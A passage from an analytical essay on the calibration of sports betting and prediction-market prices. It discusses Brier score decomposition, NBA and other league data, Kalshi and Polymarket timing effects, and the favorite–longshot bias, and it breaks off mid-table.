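Reliability is the gain from recalibrating, 0.2200 − 0.2175 = 0.0025. Resolution is the recalibrated forecast's advantage over the overall win rate, 0.2400 − 0.2175 = 0.0225. Uncertainty is the score of the overall win rate, 0.2400. In this example, miscalibration worsens the score much less than the ability to tell the games apart improves it.

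For the NBA, uncertainty is 0.5706 × 0.4294, or 0.245. The constant home-team forecast has zero reliability and resolution, so it also scores 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for every game. The moneylines scored 0.199, and the 0.046 difference equals their resolution minus any miscalibration.

The reliability term is never exactly zero in practice, because luck moves win rates away from the prices even when the prices are perfect. With ten bins and the 9,695 NBA games in this data set, luck adds about 0.0002 on average. With 20 bins and 1,421 games it adds about 0.002, as much as an error of five percentage points in the price of every game. Prices also vary within a bin, so the three parts do not add up exactly to the score of the original prices. Siegert puts the difference into reliability, while earlier researchers put it into resolution, so reliability figures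 from different studies may not be comparable.

### Calibration within groups

Suppose a league's popular teams and its other teams play the same number of games at a price of 60 percent. The popular teams win 57 percent of theirs and the others win 63 percent. Together they win 60 percent, so the calibration plot is perfect, although every price is wrong by three percentage points.

Correcting the mistake would barely improve the Brier score. A price of 60 percent for every team scores 0.2400, and the correct prices of 57 and 63 percent would score 0.2391. Murphy's decomposition counts the 0.0009 difference as missing resolution, like any other information left out of the price, and not as miscalibration, because the overall win rate matches the price. To find the error, a researcher has to suspect that popularity matters and check whether C(p) = p separately for popular teams and for the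 rest.

Calibration can differ greatly between groups. On Kalshi, Le estimated that contracts priced at 75 cents paid off 88.6 percent of the time in politics and 69.1 percent of the time in weather. A plot of all Kalshi contracts would blend the two categories.

Prices can also be grouped by when the trades happened. Moshrefi found that hockey contracts trading between 10 and 40 cents in the last ten minutes before the market closed, at the end of the game, almost never paid off. Prices from one and a half to four hours before the close were nearly perfectly calibrated. A study that pools trades made before and during games may report miscalibration that is absent from the final pre-game price, or miss miscalibration that is present in it.

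Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. Le estimated slopes for 216 combinations of subject, time remaining and trade size on Kalshi. Roughly half of the variation among the slopes was noise when the standard errors accounted for correlation between contracts on the same event. A difference between groups is more convincing if there was a reason to expect it before anyone looked at the data.

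### Mispriced does not mean profitable

In the NBA data used in *Predictability in Major League Sports*, the bookmakers' margin averaged 5.1 percent, so each side of an even game is priced at about 52.5 percent. The 50 percent forecast must be wrong by more than about 2.5 percentage points before a bet on either team is profitable on average.

With the same margin, the break-even rate changes with the price. Under proportional scaling, it is the implied probability times 1.051, or 94.6 percent for a 90 percent favorite and 10.5 percent for a 10 percent underdog.

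In the example of popular teams, the break-even rate at a price of 60 percent is 63.06 percent. The less popular teams win 63 percent, so a bettor who backed them every time would still lose 0.1 percent of the money staked. A bettor who always backed the popular teams would lose 9.6 percent. The bias therefore costs some customers a lot, but nobody at this sportsbook can profit from it. Because the margin is so narrow, that conclusion depends on how the researcher removed the sportsbook's margin from the prices. If the 60 percent came from equal subtraction, the break-even rate is 62.5 percent and betting on the less popular teams returns a profit of 0.7 percent.

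Trading costs can also make a wrong price on a prediction market unprofitable to exploit. Angelini and De Angelis found that during NBA games, Kalshi's price moved only about 0.64 points in the first minute for every point their model's win probability moved. Much of the rest followed over the next several minutes, so the price was predictably wrong. Trading on this delay still lost money when buying at the ask and selling at the bid.

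Studies of returns and studies of calibration can therefore describe the same prices differently. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, report that cheap Kalshi contracts win far less often than they need to in order to break even after fees. Part of that shortfall can come from the fees. If a five-cent contract carries a one-cent fee, it must win 6 percent of the time to break even, so buyers lose a sixth of their money on average even if its true probability of winning is exactly 5 percent.

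A bookmaker can also lose money on calibrated prices. If home teams won 57 percent of games and a sportsbook priced every home team at 57 percent, customers would back the strong ones and bet against the weak ones, and the sportsbook would lose money even with a 5 percent margin.

### Whether a price is an average belief

Manski (2005) showed in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* that a prediction market's price need not be the average belief of the people trading, though people often describe it as what the market believes.

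In his model, traders have fixed budgets and care only about their average profit. At a price of 36 cents, anyone who thinks the Chargers' chance is above 36 percent spends the whole budget on them, and everyone else spends the whole budget on the Chiefs. Each Chargers contract needs a matching Chiefs contract, and the pair costs one dollar, so 36 cents of every dollar must come from people backing the Chargers. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, the price settles where

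price = share of traders whose belief is above the price

At 36 cents, therefore, 36 percent of traders think the Chargers are underpriced, but we can't infer from the price how far their estimates are above it. If they all put the chance barely above 36 percent and everyone else thinks the Chargers cannot win, the average belief is about 13 percent. If they are all certain the Chargers will win and everyone else puts the chance just below 36 percent, the average is about 59 percent. In general, at price p, the average belief can be anywhere between p² and 2p − p².

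These are extreme cases, but ordinary disagreement also moves the price. If beliefs are spread evenly between 26 and 46 percent, the average is 36 percent and the price in Manski's model is 38.3 cents. In the model, disagreement pushes the prices of underdogs up toward 50 cents.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that real traders do not bet everything they have on a small disagreement. Their main model uses log utility, a standard description of a cautious investor, under which a trader with wealth y and belief q buys

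x = y(q − p) / [p(1 − p)]

contracts, and a negative number means a bet on the other side. With $1,000 and a belief of 40 percent, such a trader buys about 174 Chargers contracts at 36 cents, for $62.50. Manski's trader would buy 2,778. Because purchases are proportional to the gap between belief and price, the two sides balance exactly when the price equals the average belief. If richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones, the price is an average weighted by wealth.

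At other levels of risk aversion, the price is usually within one percentage point of the average belief when beliefs span ten points. The gap grows when people disagree more or the price is near zero or one. Gjerstad independently reached a similar conclusion in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*. Wolfers and Zitzewitz call Manski's assumptions the worst case.

The researchers also used data from Probability Football, a free contest that asked players for the chance of each team winning in every NFL game from 2000 to 2003. About 1,320 players answered for a typical game. Real-money market prices were close to the players' average belief. Where the two differed, the price was farther from 50 percent than the average, the opposite of what Manski's model predicts. The evidence is indirect, because the players were not necessarily the people who traded in the market.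 The researchers also left out about 40 percent of the players, who had often answered zero or 100 percent.

In the final version of his paper, Manski accepted that a price depends jointly on traders' beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk, and maintained that the term "market probability" is therefore imprecise. That seems right as a point about language, and it applies even more to a sportsbook, where customers do not set the price directly.

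Calibration can still be tested, because the test compares prices with results and doesn't require knowing what anyone believed. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a blog post on Manski's first draft, argued that supporters of these markets only ever claimed that the price predicts well. If Manski's model is right and the traders' average belief of 36 percent is accurate, teams priced at 38.3 cents will win 36 percent of the time, and a plot with enough games will show the difference. A price that matches the traders' average belief can also fail the test if that belief is wrong.

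## How well calibrated pre-game prices are

From the 2008–09 season to 2024–25, NBA home teams won about as often as their moneylines implied, according to *Predictability in Major League Sports*. The study used odds on 19,512 regular-season games from OddsPortal, a website that archives bookmakers' prices, and averaged the listed bookmakers' raw probabilities for each game. It does not give the times of these prices, so they may not be closing prices.

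### Three tests on the NBA

The study scored only the 9,695 games in the second halves of the seasons, because the two forecasts it compared with the prices rely on earlier results. The simpler forecast sets every home team's chance of winning to the share of games that home teams have won so far that season. The other, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each team a strength number estimated from who has beaten whom. A team with strength 2 has a two-in-three chance of beating a team with strength 1. The model does not use scores, injuries or home advantage, so it is not a demanding benchmark.

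The moneylines had a Brier score of 0.199, against 0.218 for the Bradley–Terry model and 0.245 for the home-advantage baseline. The moneyline favorite won 69.4 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model picked the winner in 65.2 percent of games, and always picking the home team was right in 57.1 percent.

The moneyline points on the study's calibration plot lie very close to the diagonal. The table gives approximate win rates, calculated from the returns the study reports for bets in each price range, assuming the average price is the middle of the range. It leaves out the 385 games at the two extremes, where the middle of the range is a poor estimate of the average price.

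| Home team's implied probability | Games | Approximate win rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | 378 | 14.1% | 1.8 |
| 20–30% | 733 | 23.7% | 1.6 |
| 30–40% | 1,058 | 33.5% | 1.5 |
| 40–50% | 1,295 | 43.1% | 1.4 |
| 50–60% | 1,475 | 53.5% | 1.3 |
| 60–70% | 1,621 | 65.8% | 1.2 |
| 70–80% | 1,508 | 75.5% | 1.1 |
| 80–90% | 1,242 | 85.2% | 1.0 |

Every win rate is within two percentage points of the middle of its range, and luck could explain any one of the gaps. But in all five ranges below 60 percent, home teams won slightly less often than their prices implied. Across those 4,939 games, the gap is about 1.5 points, a little over two standard errors. This is weak evidence of a real error, because the grouping was chosen after seeing the numbers. An error of 1.5 points would also be smaller than the bookmaker's margin on either team.

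Angelini and De Angelis tested Kalshi's closing prices on 1,421 NBA games played between April 2025 and May 2026. They took the closing price as the last midpoint before the first recorded play, so it includes any late line-up news. When they regressed the result on this price, the slope was 0.985 (standard error 0.044) and the intercept was 0.006 (standard error 0.022). Both are well within one standard error of the values for perfect calibration, one and zero. The 95 percent interval for the slope runs from about 0.90 to 1.07. At those limits, a team priced at 80 cents would win about 77 or 82 percent of the time, so the test rules out large errors but not small ones.

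The asterisks in their results table could mislead a reader. The slope of 0.985 has three, and according to the note, asterisks on the price coefficients mark a significant difference from one. But the slope is only a third of a standard error below one and more than 22 standard errors above zero, so the asterisks make sense only as a test against zero. The table is inconsistent under either test, because the slope for prices a day before the game, 0.977, has almost the same standard error and no asterisks. The text is right to describe both slopes as close to one.

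The Brier score of the closing prices was also 0.199, down from 0.204 a day earlier.

Jia and colleagues tested whether correcting Polymarket prices using past results would improve them. They fit an isotonic regression, the same merging of neighboring prices that Dimitriadis and colleagues use for calibration plots, to 1,627 games from before the 2026 season. They then applied the correction to 1,136 games from the 2026 season. The uncorrected prices scored 0.2034 and the corrected ones 0.2044, so any gaps between price and win rate in the earlier games did not recur in a usable form. A separate model based on recent trading activity also failed to improve on the price.

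The researchers also report an expected calibration error of 0.0275, or 2.75 percentage points. To calculate it, they sorted the prices into 20 bins, measured the gap between the average price and the win rate in each bin, and averaged those gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. Luck alone produces errors of this size when bins are small. Even if every price had been exactly right, a sample of 1,136 games spread over price ranges typical of the NBA would have shown an average error of about three points, so the Polymarket result is what one would expect from calibrated prices.

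The Polymarket price in this test is the volume-weighted average of all pre-game trades, some made days before the game, rather than a closing price.

### Why the scores do not rank the venues

| Venue | Games | Period | Price | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sportsbooks | 9,695 | Second halves of the 2009–2025 seasons | Average of several bookmakers | 0.199 |
| Kalshi | 1,421 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Last midpoint before the game | 0.199 |
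| Polymarket | 1,136 | 2026 season | Average of all pre-game trades | 0.203 |

Every row of this table covers different games, so the table does not show that the sportsbooks and Kalshi are tied or that Polymarket is slightly behind. Kalshi's games include playoffs, which the sportsbook data exclude, and some seasons have more one-sided games than others. Scores in the sportsbook study varied substantially from season to season.

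Even with perfect prices, chance gives the Brier score a standard error of about 0.0045 over 1,421 NBA games and 0.005 over 1,136. The gap of 0.004 between Kalshi and Polymarket is smaller than either. The kind of price used also affects the score. Jia and colleagues got a better score, 0.1999, when they averaged only the trades up to an hour before the game. This is odd, because the full average includes all of those trades and some later ones. Perhaps the two calculations cover slightly different sets of games. If so, a change of sample within one paper moved the score by nearly as much as the gap between venues.

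A fair ranking of venues requires prices for the same games at the same moment, because luck in the results is then common to both venues and largely cancels out. If two venues' prices typically differed by two percentage points on 1,421 shared games, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 0.0005, compared with about 0.007 for two separate samples like Kalshi's and Polymarket's. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026), a study of Italian soccer, compares its forecasts match by match for this reason.

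*Prediction Markets vs. Sportsbooks* (Cotti, 2026) compares win probabilities from Kalshi and the sportsbook DraftKings for the same 285 NFL games in the 2025–26 season, at three points in the week before each game. Kalshi's were slightly more accurate, but the difference was only marginally significant. One season of one league is not enough to settle which is more accurate, and the NBA data don't contradict the simplest view, that the venues are about equally good.

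### Closer contests, higher scores

Baseball and hockey prices have worse Brier scores than basketball prices. In *Predictability in Major League Sports*, the moneylines scored 0.239 in MLB and 0.236 in the NHL, against 0.199 in the NBA and 0.203 in the NFL. A forecaster who gave every team a 50 percent chance would score 0.25, only slightly worse than the baseball prices.

The Brier score depends on how one-sided the games are as well as on how good the prices are. Even when the price is exactly right, the average score is 0.09 for a 90 percent favorite, 0.16 for an 80 percent favorite and 0.25 for an even game.

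Few MLB or NHL games are one-sided. The home team's implied probability was between 40 and 60 percent in about two-thirds of the baseball games, and never above 90 percent. Both moneylines were negative, which indicates a closely matched game, in 23 percent of baseball games and 19 percent of hockey games, but in only about 7 percent of NBA and NFL games.

The last column of the table shows an estimate of what each league's moneylines would have scored if every price had been exactly right. The estimate is based on the number of games in each price range, again with the middle of each range as its average price.

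| League | Games scored | Share priced at 40–60% | Home-advantage baseline | Bradley–Terry model | Moneylines | Moneylines if exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLB | 19,301 | 65% | 0.249 | 0.245 | 0.239 | 0.239 |
| NHL | 9,478 | 59% | 0.248 | 0.245 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| NFL | 2,124 | 30% | 0.249 | 0.245 | 0.203 | 0.211 |
| NBA | 9,695 | 29% | 0.245 | 0.218 | 0.199 | 0.200 |

The baseball and hockey prices had the Brier scores expected of calibrated prices at those levels, so their higher scores are not a sign of miscalibration. Of the four leagues, only the NFL had a score noticeably different from the expected one, and it was better than expected. Favorites won 69.5 percent of NFL games, while their prices implied about 67 percent. The gap between the NFL's actual and expected Brier scores is a little over two standard errors, so it could be luck, but NFL prices may have been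 somewhat too close to 50 percent.

Calibrated prices can still leave out useful information, such as which teams are better. That is unlikely to be why baseball prices sit near 50 percent. In the other forecasts, knowing who has beaten whom improved the Brier score by only 0.004 in MLB, compared with 0.027 in the NBA, although baseball teams play about twice as many games. *How often does the best team win?* (Lopez, Matthews and Baumer, 2017) used odds from 2006 to 2016 to measure how far chance decides games in the same four leagues, and also found baseball and hockey considerably more random than basketball and football.

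Moneylines improved on the home-advantage baseline by 0.010 in baseball and 0.046 in the NBA. This difference matters when judging how informative a price is about a particular game, but it comes mainly from the sport.

Prices do not seem to have become much better at picking winners since the 1980s. *Predictability in Major League Sports* compares its results with those Hal Stern published in 1997. In Stern's data, the market's favorite won 71 percent of NBA games in 1985–86, 67 percent of NFL games from 1988 to 1993 and 55 percent of National League baseball games in 1986. The recent figures are 69.4 percent for the NBA, 69.5 percent for the NFL and 58.6 percent for baseball. The study attributes the differences to chance, since single seasons vary by about as much. It also suggests that teams may have become more evenly matched, which would hide any improvement in the prices.

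### Soccer

Soccer Brier scores are on a different scale because they usually add up the squared errors for the home win, the draw and the away win. A forecast of one-third for each outcome scores 0.667. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), which compared AI forecasters with bookmakers on 104 matches, reports a Brier score of 0.498 for the closing odds. Adding up the errors for both teams in the same way would double the NBA's score from 0.199 to 0.398. The rest of the gap reflects the third outcome and the mix of matches. The soccer sample is also small, and the 95 percent interval for its score runs from 0.424 to 0.584.

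Many soccer studies prefer the ranked probability score, which takes account of the order of the outcomes. A draw is closer to a home win than an away win is. The score adds up the probabilities from the home win onward and compares the running totals with what happened:

ranked probability score = ½[(h − H)² + (h + d − H − D)²]

Here h and d are the forecast probabilities of a home win and a draw. H is 1 if the home team wins and 0 otherwise, and D is 1 if the match is drawn and 0 otherwise. If the forecast is 60 percent for the home team, 20 percent for a draw and 20 percent for the away team, the ranked probability score is 0.20 if the match is drawn and 0.50 if the away team wins, while the Brier score is 1.04 in both cases. The closing odds in *LLM-SoccerArena* had a ranked probability score of 0.150. None of these scores can be compared with a Brier score for basketball.

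Whether soccer prices are calibrated depends on the type of bet. Whelan and Hegarty found that the three-way market overpriced longshots, while in the Asian handicap market the average return on a bet did not depend on its chance of winning. They also describe a new method for converting handicap odds into forecasts of the match result, and conclude that these forecasts are efficient. Calibrated soccer forecasts could therefore be derived from the handicap odds, but not from the three-way odds that most people would look at first.

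### Long before the game

Prices from different times before a game may not be equally reliable. Le compared sports contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket at different times before they closed, using trades up to the end of 2025. The calibration slopes below are for log-odds, so a slope above one means prices are too close to 50 percent. The last column converts Kalshi's slope into a win rate for a 70-cent contract, ignoring the intercept.

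| Time before the contract closed | Kalshi slope | Polymarket slope | Win rate at 70 cents on Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 1.10 | – | 72% |
| 1–3 hours | 0.96 | – | 69% |
| 3–6 hours | 0.90 | 0.92 | 68% |
| 6–12 hours | 1.01 | 1.09 | 70% |
| 12–24 hours | 1.05 | 1.00 | 71% |
| 1–2 days | 1.08 | 1.09 | 71% |
| 2–7 days | 1.04 | 1.03 | 71% |
| 1–4 weeks | 1.24 | 0.95 | 74% |
| Over a month | 1.74 | 1.34 | 81% |

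This table measures time to the close of the contract, which for a single game is about when the game ends. The median NBA game in Angelini and De Angelis's data lasted 139 minutes, so trades in the last hour took place during play, as did many of those between one and three hours before the close. The table omits Polymarket figures for those two rows because its trade times are uncertain by about three hours, which makes the slopes unreliable.

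From three hours to a week before the close, the slopes stay between 0.90 and 1.09 on both exchanges. A 70-cent contract on Kalshi wins between 68 and 71 percent of the time throughout that period. Both exchanges have their lowest slope at three to six hours, so prices may be slightly too extreme shortly before a game, but the exchanges list many of the same games and are not independent tests. Le found that standard errors grouped by event were about 50 times larger than those that treat every trade as independent, so differences of a few hundredths between rows mean little.

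Prices more than a month ahead are clearly too close to 50 percent, with a slope of 1.74. Few people trade a single game that early, so most of these contracts are probably on longer-term questions, such as who will win a championship. The slope is therefore a reason to distrust a preseason title price, but it has little bearing on the price of a game that starts tonight.

Across all horizons, Kalshi's sports contracts had an expected calibration error of 0.008, less than one percentage point. Contracts priced at 75 cents paid off 77.6 percent of the time. Trade size made almost no difference to calibration, unlike in politics.

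The Brier score for these sports contracts was 0.185, which looks better than any of the NBA scores above, but it includes trades made during games, when part of the result is already known. Angelini and De Angelis found that during play, Kalshi's current price scored 0.164, while the closing price, held fixed from tipoff, scored 0.211. Mixing trades from before and during games therefore makes a market look like a better pre-game forecaster than it is.

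### During the game

Moshrefi divided 23 million Kalshi trades on NBA, MLB and NHL games from March to May 2026 into five groups by how long before the end of the game each trade took place. These groups do not cleanly separate pre-game trades from trades made during play.

| Time before the end of the game | When the trades took place | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 minutes | During play | Prices much too close to 50% |
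| 10–30 minutes | During play | Mild version of the same error |
| 30–90 minutes | During play | Close to perfect |
| 90–240 minutes | Before and during play | Close to perfect |
| Over 240 minutes | Before the start | Unclear |

Only the last group consists almost entirely of pre-game trades, and the paper describes it inconsistently. It lists contracts traded well before the start among the most miscalibrated, but elsewhere calls the distortion long before the end "small or noisy". The results for this group may differ between leagues. The group includes trades from an hour or two to several days before tipoff, so it cannot show how well calibrated closing prices were. The NBA closing prices studied by Angelini and De Angelis are better evidence for that.

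The result for the last ten minutes is much clearer. The log-odds slope was 1.62 in the NBA, 2.05 in MLB and 4.56 in the NHL. With no other distortion, a team priced at 70 cents would have won about 80 percent of the time in basketball, 85 percent in baseball and 98 percent in hockey. Moshrefi suggests that people holding losing positions late in a game pay too much for the other side as insurance. She also lists other possible explanations, including herding and the departure of well-informed traders, and notes that the data are not enough to distinguish between them.

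Part of the pattern may come from grouping trades by the time left until the game's actual end, which nobody knows when the trade is made. Suppose a hockey team is one goal behind with five minutes left and trades at 15 cents. If it loses without tying the score, the trade falls in the last ten minutes. If it ties the score, the game goes to overtime, and the same trade may now be 20 minutes from the end. The last-ten-minutes group therefore leaves out many of the trades on which the trailing team recovered. Trailing teams in that group would seem to almost never win, even if every price had been right at the time. This would also fit the order of the leagues, since one late goal can extend a hockey game, while a basketball team has many chances to score in regulation. Grouping trades by the scheduled time remaining would avoid the problem.

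Evidence from soccer on the Betfair exchange is mixed. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) benchmarked its models against Betfair's in-play prices. Over 27,710 forecasts, those prices had a calibration slope of 1.01 and an expected calibration error of 0.013, and the models' forecasts tended to be overconfident by comparison. In a separate study of the exchange, Whelan found that prices before the match and early in play behaved much as his model of an exchange predicts. Later in the match, people who backed longshots lost heavily, even when they had posted the offer themselves and so avoided the cost of accepting someone else's price.

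## Do longshots cost too much?

In many betting markets, a dollar bet on an unlikely winner loses more on average than a dollar bet on a likely one, a pattern economists call the favorite–longshot bias. Richard Griffith described it at American racetracks in 1949, and later researchers found it in British horse racing, European soccer, tennis and college basketball. If NBA moneylines have it too, the price of a heavy underdog overstates the team's chance of winning.

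### Returns and calibration can disagree

Some researchers test for the bias by checking whether bets on longshots lose more per dollar than bets on favorites. Others test calibration by checking whether longshots win less often than their implied probability. Only the calibration test depends on the method used to convert prices into probabilities.

In the college basketball example with the underdog at +890 and the favorite at −1150, proportional scaling gives the underdog a 9.9 percent chance and equal subtraction gives it 9.1 percent. The table shows what a researcher would conclude from many such games if either figure were the true probability.

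| Underdogs actually win | Average return on underdogs | Average return on favorites | Conclusion with proportional scaling | Conclusion with equal subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | about −2% | about −2% | No bias | Longshots too cheap |
| 9.1% | about −10% | about −1% | Longshots too expensive | No bias |

Proportional scaling assumes that every bet loses the same percentage on average, so a calibration test that uses it also tests that assumption. Equal subtraction assumes that longshot bets lose a larger percentage than favorite bets. Prices converted this way can look perfectly calibrated even when the percentage loss on longshots is ten times that on favorites. A forecaster can correct for this bias by choosing the right conversion, but the choice doesn't change how much bettors lose on longshots.

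### Customers or bookmakers

One explanation is that bettors know the true chances but love risk, so they accept a worse average return for a small chance of a big win, as lottery players do. Another, which was Griffith's view, is that they overestimate small probabilities. In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, people also treat unlikely events as likelier than they are.

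Longshots may cost too much because bettors like risk or because they misjudge probabilities. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias*, used 5.6 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001 and showed that either theory can explain the prices of simple bets on the winner. The theories predict different prices for more complicated bets, such as naming the first two horses in order, and the actual prices of those bets fit the theory of misjudged probabilities better.

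Racetracks usually pool the stakes and divide them among the winners, so bettors' tastes and mistakes directly affect the odds. Bookmakers set their own odds, and Whelan (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market*, argues that competition between them should stop those tastes and mistakes from creating a bias. If a longshot has a 20 percent chance and bookmakers need 5 cents of every dollar staked for costs and profit, the competitive decimal odds are 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. Some bettors might accept 4.00, but the bookmaker would then keep an average of 20 cents per dollar, and a rival could take those customers by offering 4.50.

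Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Disagreement and Market Structure in Betting Markets*, use a model to show that longshot bettors respond less to a change in the odds than favorite bettors do. A monopolist would therefore take more of its margin from longshots, while competing bookmakers would not.

Shin's explanation is that bookmakers shorten the odds on longshots to protect themselves from bettors with inside information. If so, the bias should be larger where inside information is likely, as in a minor horse race. Whelan doubts that this explanation applies to the major leagues, where the media report most of what matters about the teams.

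His own explanation is that bookmakers dislike risk. In the example above, the favorite's competitive odds are 0.95/0.80, or 1.19. Suppose that 100 potential customers are right on average, but their estimates of the favorite's chance are spread evenly between 70 and 90 percent. The 29 who put it above 84.2 percent want to bet on the favorite, and the roughly 45 who put it below 78.9 percent want to bet on the longshot. If each bets a dollar, the bookmaker keeps about $40 if the favorite wins and loses about $140 if the longshot wins.

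Both bets have the same expected profit, but a cautious bookmaker would rather take less money on the longshot. So it offers worse odds on the longshot and better odds on the favorite, and equally cautious rivals do not undercut it. In this model, the bias survives competition and grows as games become more one-sided. That resembles the pattern Whelan found in 56,004 professional tennis matches from 2011 to 2022, where losses rose steeply for the most extreme longshots. It is less clear why a large sportsbook, which spreads its risk over thousands of games, would be so cautious about any one of them.

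### The reverse bias in baseball and hockey

Woodland and Woodland found the opposite pattern in baseball. In *Market Efficiency and the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (1994), they found that underdogs were a better bet than favorites in the 1978 to 1989 seasons, though not by enough to earn a profit. In *The Reverse Favourite–longshot Bias and Market Efficiency in Major League Baseball* (2003), they found a reverse bias of almost the same strength in the 1990s.

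Hockey looked more promising for bettors. In *Market Efficiency and Profitable Wagering in the National Hockey League*, Woodland and Woodland (2001) identified simple rules that made money between 1990 and 1996. They added ten seasons in *The Reverse Favorite-Longshot Bias in the National Hockey League* (2011) and found that the reverse bias lasted for three of those seasons and disappeared in the other seven. They reported that the reverse bias in baseball persisted.

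The midpoint formula behind the baseball result may have created the apparent bias. It counts a $160 bet on a −160 favorite as one unit, the same as a $100 bet on the underdog. Gandar, Zuber and colleagues pointed out in *Re-examining the betting market on Major League Baseball games* (2002) that this overstates the bookmaker's commission and so makes the underdog's implied probability too low. For the game with odds of +890 and −1150, Berkowitz and colleagues calculated a commission of 11.6 percent by the original method and 2.1 percent by the corrected one. After the correction, the tests no longer rejected an efficient market.

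Berkowitz and his co-authors rechecked the 26 moneylines in the original baseball data at the 10 percent significance level. Favorites' win rates differed significantly from the probabilities implied by the prices at two moneylines with proportional scaling, and at three with either equal subtraction or the original formula. Chance alone would produce two or three such differences.

Gandar, Zuber and Johnson (2004), in *A Reexamination of the Efficiency of the Betting Market*, made the same correction for hockey. The correction does not explain the profits from some betting rules in hockey, because profits depend on the odds and the results, not on the formula used for the commission. But if a rule worked for six seasons and stopped working a few years later, its success could have been due to luck or to a real error in the odds that bettors later corrected.

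More recent baseball data point toward the usual bias, in which longshots are overpriced. *Prospect Theory and the Favorite Long-Shot Bias in Baseball* (2023) covers 30,510 games from 2010 to 2022 and ranks teams by their recent run differential (runs scored minus runs allowed) relative to their opponents'. Opening prices understated the strongest teams' chances of winning and overstated the weakest teams' chances, with no significant bias in between. Because the paper sorts games by recent scoring instead of price, the result may reflect bettors neglecting scoring records as much as a preference for longshots.

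The direction of the bias can also differ between betting venues for the same sport. Angelini, De Angelis and Singleton (2021) found a reverse bias in soccer prices on a betting exchange, while researchers have repeatedly found the ordinary bias in bookmakers' soccer odds.

### Returns in four American leagues

For each of its ten ranges of the home team's implied probability, *Predictability in Major League Sports* also reports what bettors would have earned by backing every favorite or every underdog. Bets on extreme favorites and underdogs did not do significantly better than other bets, so the paper concludes that there is no bias in either direction.

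Yet in eight of the ten NBA ranges, bets on favorites lost less than bets on underdogs. Ten coin tosses produce at least eight heads 5.5 percent of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence. The table below makes better use of the data by pooling ranges with the same underdog probability, such as games with a 15 percent home team and games with an 85 percent home team. The last column shows how much bets on underdogs would have lost if equal subtraction were the right conversion. If proportional scaling were right, bets on favorites and underdogs alike would have lost about 4.8 percent.

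| Underdog's implied probability | NBA games | Loss on favorites | Loss on underdogs | Standard error of underdog loss (points) | Underdog loss expected under equal subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–50% | 2,770 | 4.8% | 5.2% | 2.0 | 5.4% |
| 30–40% | 2,679 | 3.3% | 7.9% | 2.5 | 6.9% |
| 20–30% | 2,241 | 3.8% | 7.5% | 3.5 | 9.7% |
| 10–20% | 1,620 | 4.1% | 7.0% | 5.6 | 16.2% |
| Under 10% | 385 | 2.9% | 22.7% | 18 | 35% |
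| All | 9,695 | 3.9% | 7.5% | 1.7 | 9.8% |

The 22.7 percent loss on the longest shots means little because it depends on a few upsets. It combines a 59 percent profit on 40 home underdogs with a 32 percent loss on 345 away underdogs. The profit on home underdogs required only four or five upsets, when about three were likely. If the away underdogs had an average 7 percent chance of winning, seven more upsets in 17 seasons would have cut the loss on them to about 5 percent.

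Bets on NBA underdogs lost 3.5 percentage points more than bets on favorites, with a standard error of 2.3 points, so luck could explain the gap. The underdogs' loss of 7.5 percent is about halfway between the predictions of proportional scaling and equal subtraction, and the data are consistent with both. Home underdogs lost 8.5 percent, against 2.6 percent for the favorites they faced, and away underdogs lost 6.9 percent, against 4.7 percent, so a slight overpricing of home teams does not account for the whole gap. Even if the gap is real, it has little effect on forecasts, since an underdog priced at 30 percent would win about 29 percent of the time.

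The other three leagues have gaps in the same direction.

| League | Games | Loss on favorites | Loss on underdogs | Gap (points) | Standard error of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLB | 19,301 | 5.1% | 6.0% | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| NBA | 9,695 | 3.9% | 7.5% | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| NHL | 9,478 | 4.4% | 6.0% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| NFL | 2,124 | 1.1% | 13.6% | 12.5 | 4.6 |
| All | 40,598 | 4.4% | 6.8% | 2.3 | 1.0 |

The gaps are calculated from unrounded losses. The combined gap is a little over two standard errors, which is modest evidence of an ordinary favorite–longshot bias and no evidence of a reverse one. Much of the gap comes from the NFL; without that league it is 1.7 points, still with a standard error of 1.0.

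The NFL figures also conflict with *Do Sportsbooks Accurately Price Money Line Odds?* (Krieger and Shank, 2026), which found that staking $110 on every NFL underdog's moneyline lost less than one cent per game on average. Staking the same amount on every favorite lost $4.53 per game, or 4.1 percent. Underdogs getting three points or fewer on the spread returned a profit of 6.55 percent, and those getting more than three and up to seven returned a profit of 2.17 percent.

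In *Predictability in Major League Sports*, by contrast, bets on similarly narrow NFL underdogs, priced between 40 and 50 percent, lost about 13 percent. Averaging several bookmakers' odds could not produce a difference that large, so the two studies probably cover substantially different games, and neither pattern looks safe to bet on.

### Cheap contracts on Kalshi

The evidence from prediction markets is stronger, but less of it concerns sports. In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected 313,972 prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, counting both sides of each trade. They used the last trade of each day for up to ten days before a market closed. Buyers of contracts costing ten cents or less lost more than 60 percent of the money they staked, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit.

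A small error in probability can produce a large percentage loss on a low-priced contract. If a 5-cent contract wins 3 percent of the time, its buyers lose 40 percent on average. The traders on the other side pay 95 cents, win 97 percent of the time and gain 2.1 percent on average. Before fees, the buyers' losses equal the other side's gains in dollars, but the simple average of the two percentage returns is −19 percent. That is why the average return in the Kalshi data is about −20 percent before fees.

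Kalshi's records also show who posted each offer, the "maker", and who accepted it, the "taker". Only takers paid fees in this period.

| | Makers | Takers |
|---|---|---|
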